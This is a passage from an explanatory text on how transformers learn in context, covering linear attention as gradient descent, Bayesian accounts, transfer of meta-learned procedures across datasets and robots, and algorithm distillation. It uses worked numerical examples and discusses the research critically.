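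The simplified transformer leaves out one of the usual operations. Policy evaluation involves no choice of action, so these results don't explain how a network learns to explore. They do show that a network can acquire a procedure people wrote decades ago without anyone writing it into the network. The procedure's update has the same form as the gradient step in the courier example, an error multiplied by an input and a small constant.

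### Search and generality

The behaviour that looked most like planning came from the two-step task, where each of two actions usually leads to a different place. As in the later model of the prefrontal cortex, the network switched actions when a planner would, but Wang and colleagues suspected that it wasn't planning. Each action's odds of reaching each place were the same in every game, and only the place with the better reward changed. A network could therefore make the same choices as a planner without comparing options, by remembering which place had the better reward and choosing the action that it had learned in training usually led there.

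They thought more varied training might produce something closer to planning, and cited a 2007 experiment by Ilin and co-authors. In it, recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a standard planning method that works out the value of each position from the values of the positions it leads to. Because the maze was new every time, the networks could not solve it by memorizing a fixed action for each place.

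The same dependence on training tasks limits how general these learners are. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose chances of paying always added up to 1, so a loss on one arm meant the other was more likely to pay. These networks learned fast because their learning covered only the possibilities that came up in training. They beat networks trained on unrelated arms when tested on new machines of this type, but did worse on machines with unrelated arms, presumably because they still responded to a loss on one arm by favoring the other.

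Gradient descent can therefore build a network that goes on learning after its weights are frozen, as experiments with slot machines, simple functions and small mazes have shown. But most of these experiments tested the network on new tasks from the same family as its training tasks, or from a closely related one. A person who has learned many card games can usually learn chess, and none of these experiments shows a network generalizing that far.

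## What procedure does a transformer run when it learns from its context?

When a small transformer is trained on simple problems, researchers can often write the procedure it runs on its context as a formula. In several cases, the transformer performs a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt without changing its own weights.

### What an attention layer computes

A transformer handles its input as a sequence of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that stands for a word or, in most of these experiments, a worked example. Only the transformer's attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token by fixed weight matrices to produce three new lists, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer gives every key a score by multiplying it entry by entry with that token's query and adding up the products. In standard attention,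 a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the layer adds the values to the token in those proportions.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores:

output = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

Here q is the query of the token being updated, and k_i and v_i are the key and value of token i.

### One layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the answer that goes with 3. The simplest model is y = wx, with a single weight. If w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error, added up over both examples, one step of gradient descent gives

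w = 0 + 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

The prediction for 3 is then 3.

A linear attention layer can produce the same prediction without calculating w. Let each example's key be its input and its value be its answer, and let the query be 3. Scaled by 0.1, the layer's output is

0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

The 3 and the 6 in the brackets are the scores, 1 × 3 and 2 × 3. The two calculations agree for any set of examples because they do the same arithmetic in a different order. Gradient descent adds up answers times inputs and then multiplies by the query, while attention multiplies each input by the query before adding. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this also holds for inputs made of many numbers and for starting weights other than zero.

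A second layer can take a second step. The first layer updates the example tokens as well as the query token, subtracting the prediction of w = 1 from each answer. The answers 2 and 4 become the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, bringing the prediction to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gets the same result, because its second step raises w to 1.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6, but a single pass can take only as many steps as there are layers.

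Most problems don't involve a straight-line relationship, but the other layers of a transformer can sometimes convert them into ones that do. In the planet example, squaring the fall time t is enough, because t² = (2/g)h. A drop of 20 metres in 4 seconds gives 16 = 0.8 × 20, so a drop of 5 metres has t² = 4 and takes 2 seconds. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this kind of combination of layers on sine waves of varying height and position, with ten points from each. The trained transformer behaved much like a network they had set up to take one gradient step on its final layer.

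### Whether training finds these weights

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, each with ten inputs and ten examples, never repeating a problem. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 problems. The predictions were almost identical, and after a simple rescaling the trained weights matched the ones in the proof.

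The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. When the experimenters applied the layer 50 times in a row, with each update cut by a quarter, its error fell steadily and matched that of repeated gradient steps.

For a single linear layer, a step of this kind is provably the best that training could find. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, showed that weights with the lowest possible average loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step size to the scale of each input. If the inputs are independent and input i has variance λ_i, its step size with n examples is

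1 / ((n + 1)λ_i/n + (Σ_k λ_k)/n)

For two inputs with variances of 9 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.09 and 0.48 with ten examples, and rise to 0.11 and 1 with a very large number of examples. Preconditioning corrects for differences in scale like the one that favoured the distance weight in the courier calculation. The smaller steps with ten examples limit the harm from an unrepresentative sample.

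*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a similar result for differently distributed data. Ahn and colleagues also report that Zhang and co-authors proved that gradient descent reaches the best weights in the one-layer case, so small steps provably lead to a learner there. For deeper networks in general, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain gradient-like settings of the weights are critical points, where the loss has no slope. These settings may not be the best ones, but the loss there was close to zero in their three-layer experiments.

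Deeper networks also improve on plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer and five-layer models that were more accurate than two and five ordinary steps, respectively. The models matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps so that the next step makes faster progress.

The one-layer result is less surprising than it looks, because linear attention already has almost the form of a gradient step. Given examples as tokens, a linear attention layer can do little except multiply answers by inputs and add up the results. Von Oswald and colleagues build on earlier work showing that linear attention is equivalent to "fast weights", a 1992 design in which one network rapidly changes the connections of another. Also, a first step from w = 0 doesn't correct any errors. The error at that point is simply the answer, so tallying how inputs and answers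 go together would give the same number. Later layers are better evidence, because gradient descent would require them to work on the remaining errors and nothing in the design forces them to do that.

### Comparing predictions with textbook methods

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked which known method the predictions of transformers with softmax attention and up to 16 layers most resembled. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), one gradient step predicts 3 for the query 3. Least squares, which finds the weight with the smallest total squared error, gives w = 2 and predicts 6. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights, which gives w = 10/(5 + λ), and with λ = 1 it predicts 5. Because these predictions differ, a network's predictions indicate which method it is closest to.

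Their main network had 16 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on problems with eight inputs. Its predictions matched least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. They were much further from the predictions made by taking one gradient step or by averaging the answers to the most similar examples.

With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly. If both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2, for instance, the weights could be 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. The network's predictions matched those made with the smallest weights that fit, which here are 1 and 1. When the experimenters added noise to the answers, the predictions instead matched those of ridge regression with the penalty that gives the lowest average error for that amount of noise.

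The closest-matching algorithm also depended on the number of layers. Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

A transformer whose predictions match least squares could still be running gradient descent, because repeated gradient steps from zero also end at the least-squares answer. In the small example, they also reach weights of 1 and 1, since every step changes both weights equally. The transformer could instead calculate the solution directly from the examples. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer could do either, and *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) describes transformers that approximate ridge regression as closely as desired.

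Akyürek and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the transformer's activations. The probes could read the sums of inputs times answers from around layer 7, and the fitted weights from around layer 12. Both methods use those sums to compute the weights, so the results support the idea that the network fits a model inside its activations but don't show which method it uses.

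### Predicting the next item

All of these networks trained on prompts already arranged as examples and answers, which is meta-learning by design. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next number in a sequence, which is closer to how language models train. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule. A sequence that begins 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so a network that can form these pairs has the same two examples as before.

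After the first layer of the trained transformers, a probe could read the previous item from the current position almost perfectly. Later layers improved the prediction step by step. In a standard transformer with seven attention layers, the error fell with the length of the sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an improved gradient method. This agreement is more convincing because the experimenters had tuned that method for accuracy, not to resemble the transformer. In deep networks with only linear attention, they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) with a 16-parameter formula and lose almost no accuracy.

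They then gave the frozen transformers ordinary regression examples, which the transformers had never trained on. The error fell as the number of examples grew, though it often rose briefly at first, as it does in language models. It rose because the pairing step also joins one example's answer to the next example's input. A prompt that lists the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) as 1, 2, 2, 4, for instance, also contains the pair (2, 2).

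These networks came to learn from examples, although nobody set them that task. This supports 4a, the view that gradient descent will build an inner learner by itself. But the hidden rule changed with every sequence, like the arm that paid out in the slot-machine game, so 4b predicts much the same result. The data were also synthetic numbers, not text.

The 2023 paper calls the result a mesa-optimizer. The term fits because gradient descent is a search, but the objective here is only the error on the sequence so far, not a separate goal of the network's own.

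### Softmax and implied weights

Most transformers use softmax attention, which behaves differently on the same two examples. For the query 3, the scores are 3 and 6, and softmax turns them into shares of about 5 and 95 per cent. The output is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4, or about 3.9. Because the output is an average of the answers in the prompt, it cannot exceed 4 for any query unless another part of the network rescales it.

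Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that one softmax layer could not match a gradient step on linear problems. Two attention heads can come closer, because the second can subtract most of the distortion from softmax. In the 2023 experiments, every softmax layer after the first behaved almost like linear attention if each item in the sequence contained enough numbers.

Softmax also complicates the idea that context acts as an implicit change of weights. With linear attention, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) have the same effect on every query as setting w to 1, so it is reasonable to say that the prompt has given the network a temporary weight. Dai and co-authors made a broader claim of this kind about GPT models in 2022, describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, or further training on the examples. With softmax, no single updated weight accounts for the outputs at different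 queries, since the output of 3.9 for the query 3 corresponds to a w of 1.3, and the output of about 3.5 for the query 1 corresponds to a w of about 3.5.

We can always describe the effect of context on one query as a weight change. Suppose a later layer multiplies an activation of 3 by a weight of 2, and context raises that activation to 4.5. The output rises from 6 to 9, which is also what a weight of 3 would produce without the context. This works whatever procedure produced the extra 1.5, so the description alone is not evidence of gradient descent.

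A weighted average of answers is more useful for classification, since it works like a vote. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, trained one-layer transformers on points scattered over a sphere, each labelled with the nearest of several hidden class centres. They proved that a softmax layer can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent, using a kernel, or measure of similarity, that falls off with distance. Softmax layers did better than linear ones on harder versions of the task, and both the kernel and a variable learning rate contributed.

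That learning rate depends on the query, and is lower when many examples lie near it. In ordinary gradient descent, a person sets the rate before any query arrives. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer's procedure resembles methods that keep all the examples and compare each new case with them. The same formula describes both an adaptive gradient step and a vote weighted by similarity, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

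An extreme version of the vote copies from the single best match. Researchers had already identified a circuit that does this, the induction head. It finds the earlier passage most like the current one and predicts what came next. The induction head's first stage appears during a language model's training at about the same time as the model's in-context learning improves. That stage joins neighbouring tokens, as the first layer does in the 2023 experiments, so those results are consistent with either copying or fitting a linear rule. But copying becomes much less accurate as the number of numbers in each item grows, and fitting a linear rule does not.

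*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) applies kernel regression, rather than a transformer, to in-context linear problems. Kernel regression compares whole prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. If the title's claim is right, success at such problems does not by itself show that training has built an elaborate algorithm.

### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) offered a rival account based on what the best possible prediction would be. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in a prompt, as it would infer a document's topic to predict the next sentence. They built a small artificial dataset with such concepts, and both transformers and LSTM networks trained on it learned in context. LSTM networks need no attention layers,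 so the link between attention and gradient steps can't be the whole explanation.

The ideal Bayesian prediction depends on which tasks were common in training. Suppose the weights in the training problems varied around 0, and both the weights and the noise in the answers had a variance of 1. After the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the best estimate of w is 10/6, which gives a prediction of 5 for the query 3. This is ridge regression with λ = 1, so the match that Akyürek and colleagues found with noisy data is also a match with Bayesian inference. If every training problem had instead used a weight of exactly 1 or exactly 2, equally often, the best prediction would be about 5.8, because the examples fit a weight of 2 much better than a weight of 1. Plain gradient descent cannot represent a choice between two particular tasks. Which kind of prediction a network makes depends partly on how varied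 its training tasks were.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a network's expected squared error into the Bayes gap, which is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal one, and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. In the example with noise, that uncertainty is 1.5. A network that took one gradient step and predicted 3 would have a gap of (5 − 3)² = 4 and an expected error of 5.5. With two steps it would predict 4.5, and its expected error would be 1.75.

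They prove that the gap shrinks as the training prompts grow in number and length, if the network also has enough internal features. When the training data mix several types of task, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially as examples accumulate, leaving only the difficulty of the task itself. The bound on the gap rises in proportion to how much the inputs in use differ from those in training.

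The title claims more than the theorem proves. As with the coin tosses, any network that trains well enough will approach the Bayesian prediction. The theorem also assumes that training has found the best-fitting weights, so it does not establish whether gradient descent can find them. It covers a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, assuming their order doesn't matter.

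The Bayesian account describes the answer and the gradient account describes a way of computing it, so the two are compatible. In the noisy example, successive gradient steps give predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25 on the way to 6, so stopping after three steps comes close to the Bayesian answer of 5. Showing that a network's predictions are nearly ideal therefore does little to identify its internal procedure. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models. It uses the same model of inference over hidden concepts for prompting and for steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations directly.

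### Language models trained on real text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that any of the gradient results apply to language models. They separate two hypotheses. The first, which the proofs and small experiments support, is that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights learned from ordinary text carry out gradient descent on any well-defined task.

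The weights in the 2022 proof also look unlike those of trained models. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The weights in the proof also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, although a language model has to work with prompts of any length. These are objections to that particular construction, and weaker objections to other weights that would have the same effect.

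Another argument against the gradient-descent account is that language models are sensitive to the order of their examples, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues put eight news examples into ten different orders and found that LLaMA-7B's predictions varied more than those of a copy fine-tuned on one example at a time. However, a model that reads from left to right can't adjust the first example in light of later ones, so stacked gradient steps can also depend on order when the examples don't fit one rule exactly. This weakens the theoretical argument but doesn't explain why the measured sensitivity was so large.

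Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples in its prompt, and trained a copy of the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two models assigned clearly different probabilities to the next word, and the prompted model was usually more accurate. On film reviews, the fine-tuned model was 49 per cent accurate after training on eight examples, and needed 512 examples to reach 75 per cent. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it has already learned about it, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

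This is good evidence against the claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model runs a gradient step on a smaller model held in its activations. To test for that, Shen and colleagues retrained the value matrix of a single layer, which is a reasonable guess at where the smaller model might be, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network. They also say their universal hypothesis may be too strong. Researchers have not yet identified the procedure that language models run.

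### A familiar rule

Where researchers have identified the procedure a transformer runs when it learns from its context, that procedure often resembles gradient descent, even though the case for inner learners began with the complaint that gradient descent is too crude. The resemblance may arise partly because researchers compared small networks with methods they already knew, and many of those networks had attention layers that are close to a gradient step by design. The deeper networks matched ridge regression or least squares just as well, but those were also methods that people had already invented.

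The resemblance also suggests that the form of the update rule isn't why gradient descent usually needs so many examples. The version that runs inside the transformer needs only a few because it adjusts a small model, using features and step sizes that the outer training took hundreds of thousands of steps to prepare. A system may therefore need its own learning procedure without needing a new kind of update rule. How far such a procedure can go depends on whether those features and step sizes suit problems that the outer training didn't include.

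## Do learned procedures work on tasks unlike those they were trained on?

The simplest test is to train a network on one kind of problem, freeze its weights, and try it on another. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained transformers on pictures of handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. They wanted a learning procedure that, like gradient descent, people could reuse on almost any dataset.

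### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

Meta-learning needs a large number of tasks, and ready-made datasets are too few. Kirsch and colleagues therefore made their own tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling it in different ways. For each task they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, and turned every example (x, y) into

(Ax, ρ(y))

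For a picture with only two pixels, of brightness 3 and 1, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1) gives the new values 5 and −2. Each task applies the same matrix to all its pictures and reorders the labels, so every 7 might have the label 2. Ten labels can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, and there are infinitely many possible matrices.

Two similar 7s usually stay similar after scrambling, so a learner can still work out which pictures belong together, even though each one looks like noise to a person. But it can't use any knowledge of what a 7 looks like. The transformer receives the examples one after another and has to predict each label before seeing it, much as Hochreiter's network did with simple functions.

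The number of training tasks determined what the network learned. With few tasks, it memorised them all and answered well from the first picture, without improving as more followed. With more tasks, its accuracy rose with each example, but only on scramblings it had trained on, because it was working out which known task it faced (task location). Once there were at least 8,192 tasks and the network was large enough, accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits and on scrambled pictures of clothing.

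An ordinary classifier that sees one picture at a time never made this last change. The number of tasks it could handle grew only in proportion to its size, whereas a large enough transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number. This is roughly what Hubinger and colleagues' toy model predicts.

### A useful failure to memorise

A similar threshold appears in linear regression, where it is easier to say what the network is doing. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on a fixed number of linear problems, each with its own hidden weights.

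Suppose the only training problems were y = x and y = 2x, with some noise in the answers. A new problem follows y = 3x, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6). The best predictor for the training problems considers only the two training rules. Since y = 2x fits the examples better, it predicts 6 for an input of 3, but the right answer is 9. More examples only strengthen its preference for y = 2x. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1, which makes no assumption about particular training problems, predicts 7.5 and gets closer to 9 as examples accumulate.

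With up to about 64 training problems, the transformers behaved like the first predictor. They did as well as possible on problems from training but couldn't solve new ones. Above a threshold of about 2,900 problems, a small transformer learned much as it would have with an unlimited supply of them, and it could solve new problems.

The training run contained 128 million sequences, so near the threshold each of the 2,900 problems appeared about 44,000 times. A predictor that had memorised all of them would have had a lower training loss than the network. The network could generalise because gradient descent hadn't found that predictor. Four times as much training made little difference to the learning curves.

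So the bluntness of gradient descent, supposedly the obstacle to general learning, can also help produce it, much as Zador suggested the genome's small size can. But the new problems here were still linear, and the threshold depends on the network and the task, so nobody can calculate from these figures how varied a general learner's training would have to be.

Besides variety, it also matters whether the data is bursty, meaning that items come in clusters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, cites 2022 work by Chan and co-authors on this property. For example, a minor character's name may appear throughout one novel and in no other book. A model can't have learned about that character beforehand, so it has to use the earlier pages. Kirsch and colleagues also cite Chan's group for the view that in-context learning in language models comes from such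 properties of text.

### How well the procedure transfers

Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only on scrambled digits, then froze its weights. For each test dataset, they gave it 99 labelled pictures and had it label the hundredth. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Test pictures | Frozen transformer | Gradient descent, one example at a time | Frozen LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
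| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 25% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| House numbers | 15% | 10% | 11% |

The transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. Transfer from clothing to digits also worked but lost more accuracy.

The transformer's advantage over gradient descent is less impressive than it looks, because gradient descent made only one update per example. An engineer with 99 pictures would normally train on them many times. The transformer learned more from one pass, which is useful, but the table doesn't show that it would beat a well-run human-written method on the same pictures.

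The procedure may also be simple. A network could label each new picture by a vote among the most similar earlier ones. This would work on any of these datasets, and softmax attention is well suited to computing such a vote. Its simplicity needn't make it less general, since gradient descent is simple too. But such a procedure would help explain why the transformer learned so little from photographs, where two pictures of a dog may have few pixels in common.

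Kirsch and colleagues got much better results on photographs by using a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They passed every picture through this network and scrambled its output instead of the raw pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 100 examples rose from 19 to around 45 per cent, and the procedure still worked on the other datasets. Ordinary training had already produced features that were similar for different pictures of dogs, so the learned procedure only had to classify those features.

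### Memory, and the long wait for a learner

The LSTM failed because it had too little memory. A network with frozen weights has to fit everything it learns about a new task into the numbers it carries forward, which Kirsch and colleagues call its state. A plain recurrent network with 1,000 units has over a million weights but carries forward only 1,000 numbers. A transformer keeps keys and values for every example at every layer, so its state grows with the prompt. Kirsch and colleagues compared several designs and found that those with equally large states learned about equally well, even though they had very different numbers of weights.

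Under gradient descent, a network's weights are its state, so a network with a billion weights can store what it learns in a billion numbers. Human-written algorithms often process millions of examples. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their transformers can't yet process that many, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Training was also slow to find the procedure. The loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps, while most of the gradients were tiny, and then it dropped sharply. Much as in the parity problem, half a learning procedure helps little. The labels are reordered at random in every task, so a picture's label can't be predicted from the picture alone, and there are too many tasks to memorise.

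Networks trained on more tasks stayed stuck for longer. In runs of 50,000 steps, networks with too few tasks memorised them, and networks with too many were still stuck at the end, though larger batches widened the range in between. Task variety therefore discourages memorisation but also makes a general learning procedure harder for gradient descent to find.

Kirsch and colleagues got round this without changing the network. In part of each batch, they kept the labels in one fixed order. That part was easy to memorise, and the network moved smoothly and without delay from memorising it to learning in general. The easy tasks seem to have worked like the lower steps of a staircase function, although they say the transition needs more study. They suspect that language contains many easy sub-tasks of this kind. If so, ordinary text would provide a path to a learning procedure without anyone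 planning one, as reading 4a requires.

### Imitating a learner

The digits and clothing were labelled with the right answers. For reinforcement learning, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) instead trained a transformer to imitate a human-written learning algorithm. The researchers recorded the algorithm's actions as it improved at a task, and trained the transformer to predict the next action at every point.

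One of their tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a 9-by-9 grid. The player knows its own position but not which square holds the goal. After each attempt of 20 moves, it returns to the middle, and the goal stays where it was. The teacher starts by moving at random and slowly improves as its weights change. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 of these learning histories for each of the grid tasks.

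They reasoned that a transformer with several attempts in its context could predict the next action accurately only if it had learned how the teacher improves. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), a follow-up, gives the same rationale. Tests on new goals seemed to support this reasoning. The frozen transformer explored at first, then came close to the best possible score with much less experience than the teacher had needed. In a harder version with a hidden key and a hidden door, it did nearly as well on combinations of the two, most of which it had never seen. A transformer trained to imitate only expert play usually failed to improve.

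*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a forum post, offers a much less interesting explanation. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so a player can wander until it finds the goal and then return to the same square on every later attempt. This rule is useless for nearly anything else. It would also account for the transformer's speed, because the transformer can remember the square after one success, while the teacher has to adjust its weights a little at a time.

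The transformer that imitated experts failed, but that doesn't rule this out, because experts always reach the goal and their records contain no examples of what to do after an unrewarded attempt. The post's author would have been persuaded if a transformer trained on Dark Room had learned to collect keys and unlock boxes, but the paper contains no test of that kind.

The objection is convincing for Dark Room. It is weaker for one of the slot-machine experiments, in which the odd-numbered arms were usually better during training and the even-numbered arms were usually better in the test. The transformer had been trained to imitate UCB, a human-written method that favours arms with high payouts or few pulls so far, and it did nearly as well as UCB in the test. A network trained by Duan and colleagues' method, which uses reward and no teacher, adapted less well. It could have learned to prefer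 odd arms during training, whereas the transformer imitated a method without that preference. Still, the test tasks were slot machines like those used in training, with only the pattern of better arms reversed.

A student also can't learn what its teacher never had to do. The teachers' goals didn't change within each history, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* warns that such histories may not teach a student to notice change. If the goal in Dark Room moved after 50 attempts, a student that had learned only to return to the rewarded square would keep going back to it after the reward was gone.

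### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes made this a general objection in his 2026 argument about continual learning. He complained that researchers in this field don't distinguish learning what the teacher found out from learning how the teacher learns. In his example, someone watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, with most of the tries spent finding its weak point, and then wins in two. The watcher has learned facts about that opponent rather than the friend's way of learning them.

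As a test, Byrnes proposed cutting off the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best play, training the imitator on what remains, and letting it run. An imitator that has acquired the teacher's way of learning should keep improving past anything in the recordings, as the teacher would have done, while one that has acquired only the teacher's discoveries should level off near the best play it saw. Byrnes expected it to level off, and found it suspicious that papers in the field didn't report such an easy experiment.

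The closest published experiment seems to be in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, by Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023). They replaced the learning teacher with a fixed player that acts partly at random, and reduced the randomness over time so that the records resembled improvement. In one set of runs they stopped reducing it early, so that even the best play in the Dark Room records earned only 40 per cent of the maximum. On goals they hadn't trained on, the imitators averaged 14.08, almost 90 per cent of the maximum, compared with 6.36 for the best recorded play. In the game with the key and door, and in a three-dimensional maze, the imitators beat the best recorded play by about 75 per cent.

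This shows that an imitator can outscore its teacher, but it isn't quite Byrnes's test. In the two grid games, the teacher was an oracle that could identify the right move but sometimes made a mistake. Suppose it heads for the goal three times in five and moves at random otherwise. The most common move from any square is then the right one, so an imitator can beat the oracle by always making that move. A real learner stopped halfway through learning may never have made the better move, so the imitator would have to discover it. Zisman and colleagues found that their key-and-door teacher rarely reached the door with the key and that the imitator learned to do so anyway, but the records still contained the necessary moves.

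A commenter on Byrnes's argument reported a small test of a different sort. An LSTM network trained to imitate UCB for 50 pulls kept learning successfully up to pull 100. A network that had only memorised its training records couldn't have done this. But UCB follows the same rule at pull 100 as at pull 50, only with larger totals, so the network didn't have to find a new strategy.

### From one robot to another

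The most ambitious transfer in this line of work is between simulated robots. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) applied the scrambling idea to reinforcement learning. They recorded PPO, a widely used human-written algorithm, as it learned to control a four-legged robot called Ant. They then scrambled the robot's sensor readings and motor commands in many ways and trained a transformer on the scrambled recordings. The transformer was trained to predict actions from a later, better stage of PPO's training than the one in its context, so that it would learn in larger steps.

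In his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) reports that, without scrambling, a transformer trained on Ant walking in only one direction couldn't learn to make it walk in the other. One trained on both directions could learn either, although it sometimes picked the wrong one and stuck to it, which looks like a mistake in task location. With scrambling, the frozen transformer also improved on a robot arm, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a balancing pole, whose sensors and motors all differ from Ant's.

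The improvement was real but small. Kirsch reports that the transformer tended to learn from less experience than PPO but levelled off at a much lower score. On HalfCheetah, it scored between about −200 and −100, while the graph that includes PPO has a scale reaching 2,000. HalfCheetah usually rewards forward speed and subtracts a penalty for effort, so a robot that never moved would score about zero. The transformer may therefore have learned little more than to waste less effort on movement.

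Byrnes had asked for this kind of baseline, the score of a random or motionless robot, and wondered whether the PPO used for comparison was badly tuned. The commenter who brought up the paper initially thought one of its graphs showed the imitator surpassing its teacher. After some discussion, the commenter agreed that the transformer had probably trained on later and better play than the graph showed, and also became less confident about the transfer between robots.

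The same commenter pointed to OmniRL, a later system that trains on randomly generated worlds instead of scrambled recordings of one robot. By the commenter's account, it learns unfamiliar benchmark tasks in context and keeps improving as a learning algorithm should. But it handles only tasks with discrete observations and actions, and it doesn't do better than a decent PPO system built for the task.

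Most of these learned procedures improve quickly at first, but their final performance is limited. Laskin's transformer also needed less experience than its teacher and finished slightly below it. The human-written algorithms learn more slowly, but they work on all of these tasks, including those where the learned procedures do badly, and they can use millions of examples. A system that needs to master a task very different from its training still does better with the human-written algorithms, at least at the scale of these experiments.

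### Language models and unfamiliar subjects

These networks are far smaller than modern language models and were trained on digits, grids or a robot, so their failures don't show what a much larger model can do. Language models also train on far more varied material, which should favour a general procedure if training on text has thresholds like those found in small networks.

As with GPT-3, it is hard to find a task that such a model wasn't trained on. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) describes a way around this problem by meta-learning on several smaller datasets, where the experimenters control the network's training data. An invented puzzle also avoids direct overlap with the training data, but solving it may require only a new combination of familiar rules, not new concepts.

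Byrnes has suggested a stricter test. Engineers would train a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail because its weights are frozen. In 2026 he wrote that nobody had done the experiment.

A success would be better evidence of general learning than any of the transfers between pictures or robots. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much of statistics, physics and computing depends on linear algebra, and a model trained without any of it might fail because it was weaker overall. Engineers could remove something smaller, such as a single board game, with less harm to the model's other abilities, but a new board game would also be much closer to what the model was trained on.

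## Can automated search write better learning rules than people do?

Networks with frozen weights have mostly learned tasks close to the ones they trained on. To learn less familiar tasks, a system may have to change its weights, and a better rule for changing them would help. In 2021 Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people had written all the well-known learning algorithms. Jürgen Schmidhuber has tried to automate that work since the 1980s, but in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) he agrees that people wrote the most widely used ones. Automated search may still have found better rules that few people use yet.

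### What counts as a new rule

A program that did the arithmetic of the courier example in half the time would be a faster implementation of the same rule. Raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.1 would bring the prediction to exactly 5 minutes in one step, a large improvement that comes from tuning. A new rule would calculate the change differently. It could, for example, use only the sign of each gradient and move both weights by the same amount.

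A search can also keep the gradient step and change the target. The courier network's target was the measured time of 5 minutes. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right action, so the algorithm has to construct a target from the rewards, and much of what people write in such an algorithm is for constructing that target.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

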